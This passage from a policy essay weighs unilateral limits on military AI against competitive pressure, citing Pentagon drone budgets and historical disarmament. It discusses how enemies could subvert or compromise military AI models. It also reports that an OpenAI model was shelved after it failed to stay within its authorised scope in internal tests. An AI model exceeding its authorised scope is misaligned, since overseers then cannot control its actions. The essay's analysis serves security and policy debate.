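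An insecure model doesn't always make the whole system unsafe. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, asks whether the surrounding system stays safe and recoverable when the AI is wrong or compromised. Operators need a safe fallback, a way to isolate a compromised model, and clear rules about who decides in an emergency. A water company could let AI recommend chemical doses if a separate mechanical limit made a poisonous dose impossible. David C recommends a similar, simple rule for agents, that an AI reading someone's text should have no more power than that person has. An agent that reads emails from strangers could not then make payments.

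These defences work by giving AI less access and autonomy, so an operator that adopts them has already accepted much of the argument for limiting deployment. They are also easier to apply in an office or a power station than on a battlefield, where a drone has to act on what its camera sees and the enemy controls much of what is in front of the camera.

### The cost of holding back alone

People who oppose limits reply that an army without AI could lose a war to one that has it, and that occasional failures seem tolerable by comparison. If losing a war counted as a harm of 1,000, and abstaining raised the chance of losing by 10 percentage points, then abstaining would carry an expected harm of 100. If deployment also brought a benefit of 10, and an AI disaster counted as a harm of 1,000, deploying would be better than abstaining at any risk of disaster below 11 percent.

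Cheap drones have already changed the economics of war. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* describes American and allied forces firing expensive interceptors at much cheaper Iranian drones in recent fighting in the Middle East. An army could run out of interceptors before its enemy ran out of drones. One response is to build large numbers of cheap drones as well, which favors autonomy because a few pilots can't control thousands of drones individually. Autonomy also helps when the enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, since a drone that needs a person to approve every strike could then be useless.

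Restraint may also slow learning. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection only after a decade of break-ins, which David C offers as a warning. A general could conclude instead that armies learn to secure AI by using it, and that an army that waits will start the next war with untested systems. Defenders also need AI, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends using it to write secure code and audit systems at scale. A country that refused to do this would leave security holes open to attackers who do use AI.

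The Pentagon has clearly decided that it can't wait. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' drone operations together, Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. An internal memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its first operational stage, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress would have to pass a law to create the command, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

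The 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance programme, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Fox News puts the comparable figure a year earlier at roughly $225 million. In October Hegseth also asked for about $50 billion through a separate budget procedure, though it isn't clear whether the two requests overlap. He expects the armed forces to have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and eventually millions. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that if Congress refuses the extra money, the Pentagon may give up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones.

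Much of this money would not buy weapons that choose their own targets. More than a quarter of the $53.6 billion is for defending against drones, and another quarter is for keeping forces supplied under attack. Only $4.5 billion is specifically for "collaborative autonomy", and many of the drones may have human pilots. Still, a government planning on this scale is unlikely to accept strict limits on military autonomy unilaterally, whatever the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement turns out to mean.

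### An insecure weapon endangers its owner

The competitive objection holds only if deploying AI makes an army stronger. An army whose AI the enemy can subvert may be weaker than one without AI, so a rival's decision to deploy isn't always a reason to do the same.

Comiter gave several reasons why military AI is especially exposed. Enemies capture equipment in war, and a captured drone may contain the model that guides it. Military training data is expensive to collect, so branches share it, and one corrupted dataset could affect many weapons. An enemy that discovers a flaw can also keep it secret until a decisive battle, so the owner may see no sign of trouble before then.

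Large numbers make the problem worse. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, about ten will fail, which will hardly affect the army. If all 1,000 run the same software and there is a 1 percent chance that the enemy has found a flaw in it, the average loss is still ten drones, but the army loses either none or all of them at once. A fleet of a million identical drones would give an enemy a strong reason to look for such a flaw.

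Antena 3's *Pentagonul vrea 54 de miliarde de dolari pentru drone autonome*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, reports a warning from Peter Wallich, a former official at Britain's AI Security Institute. He said that every frontier system the institute tested in December had exploitable gaps in its safeguards, and that such flaws could endanger soldiers and civilians in a military setting. A flaw that lets a user misuse a chatbot doesn't prove that an enemy could redirect a drone, since the two may run very different software. But the test results are a bad sign if the Pentagon plans to put the same laboratories' models into its weapons.

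Policy may not have caught up with these risks. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, said that policymakers had paid too little attention to the risk of someone hacking AI. In October Hegseth asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away" to speed up adoption. Many of those rules probably concern procurement rather than security, but tests that delay a weapon can easily look like bureaucracy too. The National Security Agency, part of Hegseth's department, co-wrote the guidance that limits AI agents to low-risk tasks. That guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it doesn't directly contradict the drone programme.

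The reply has limits. A cheap attack drone that misses its target costs its owner little, and the enemy's drones will have flaws too. An army can also reduce the danger of a shared flaw by using several different models and training its soldiers to fight without AI. The reply is strongest where a subverted system could attack its owner or disable many other systems at once, and where the owner would have no time to switch to an alternative.

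### States and companies that held back alone

Governments have sometimes given up weapons without waiting for a rival to agree. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union later expanded its own programme in secret, despite the Biological Weapons Convention.

The decision still seems to have been good for the United States. It gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and continued research on vaccines and other defences. Further American work might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

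The nuclear initiatives of 1991 depended more on the other side's response. A failed coup in Moscow in August had made President George H. W. Bush worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from its ground forces and ships, and he asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with his own cuts eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service without a treaty or inspections. American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises. By American estimates, it still has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads, several times as many as the United States.

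Bush could take that risk because many of the American weapons had lost their purpose. Soviet troops were already leaving Eastern Europe, and the US Navy could sink ships without nuclear warheads. Both presidents gave up weapons their generals could do without, but the Pentagon does not see autonomous drones as dispensable today.

Nuclear command is a closer parallel. Comiter noted in 2019 that one American nuclear control system still used 1970s technology, and attributed this to the danger of cyberattacks on newer computers. Neglect probably played a part too, since government auditors had listed the system in 2016 among old ones that needed replacing. Whatever the reason, the United States ran that system without modern computers for decades and doesn't seem to have lost any advantage over Russia.

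Companies also face competition. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was unwilling to keep the promise alone because it expected to be left behind if it paused.

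That September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble, and releasing a model that might exceed its instructions could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits. The company also had an earlier version of Astra to sell in the meantime. Delaying the release, at least briefly, was therefore probably in OpenAI's own interest whatever its competitors did.

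### When restraint needs a partner

A government can limit some uses of AI today regardless of what other states do. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest case. Refusing to give agents unrestricted control of a power grid is another, because a rival gains little if American engineers approve major changes themselves, while the United States loses a lot if an agent causes a blackout. The Five Eyes guidance is realistic because the limits it recommends protect the organisations that adopt them.

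Restraint is much harder to sustain where its main disadvantage is falling behind, as with drone targeting. A company that refuses military work has a similar problem. Antena 3 reports that Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, which led to a months-long dispute. The Pentagon said it still intended to get the newest models from leading American laboratories. If one laboratory refuses and another agrees, the military may still use AI in the same way with a different supplier.

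Secure processors like those proposed by Ammann and others may offer some technical help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that they could restrict a powerful model to approved devices. A country could then show its rival that a civilian model was running only in known civilian data centres and not secretly in weapons. More speculatively, a processor inside a drone could confirm which limits its software contained. However, an army might replace that processor once a war began, and the paper treats preventing this as a very difficult problem.

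Until such checks exist, a country that limits its autonomous weapons has to accept some disadvantage or choose limits that weaken it only slightly. It could, for example, require human approval whenever the radio link works and there is time to use it, and allow a drone to act alone only against incoming missiles and other drones. It could also keep crews trained to operate without AI. That would make it less dependent on systems an enemy might subvert and better able to accept a stricter rule if its rival offered to follow one too.
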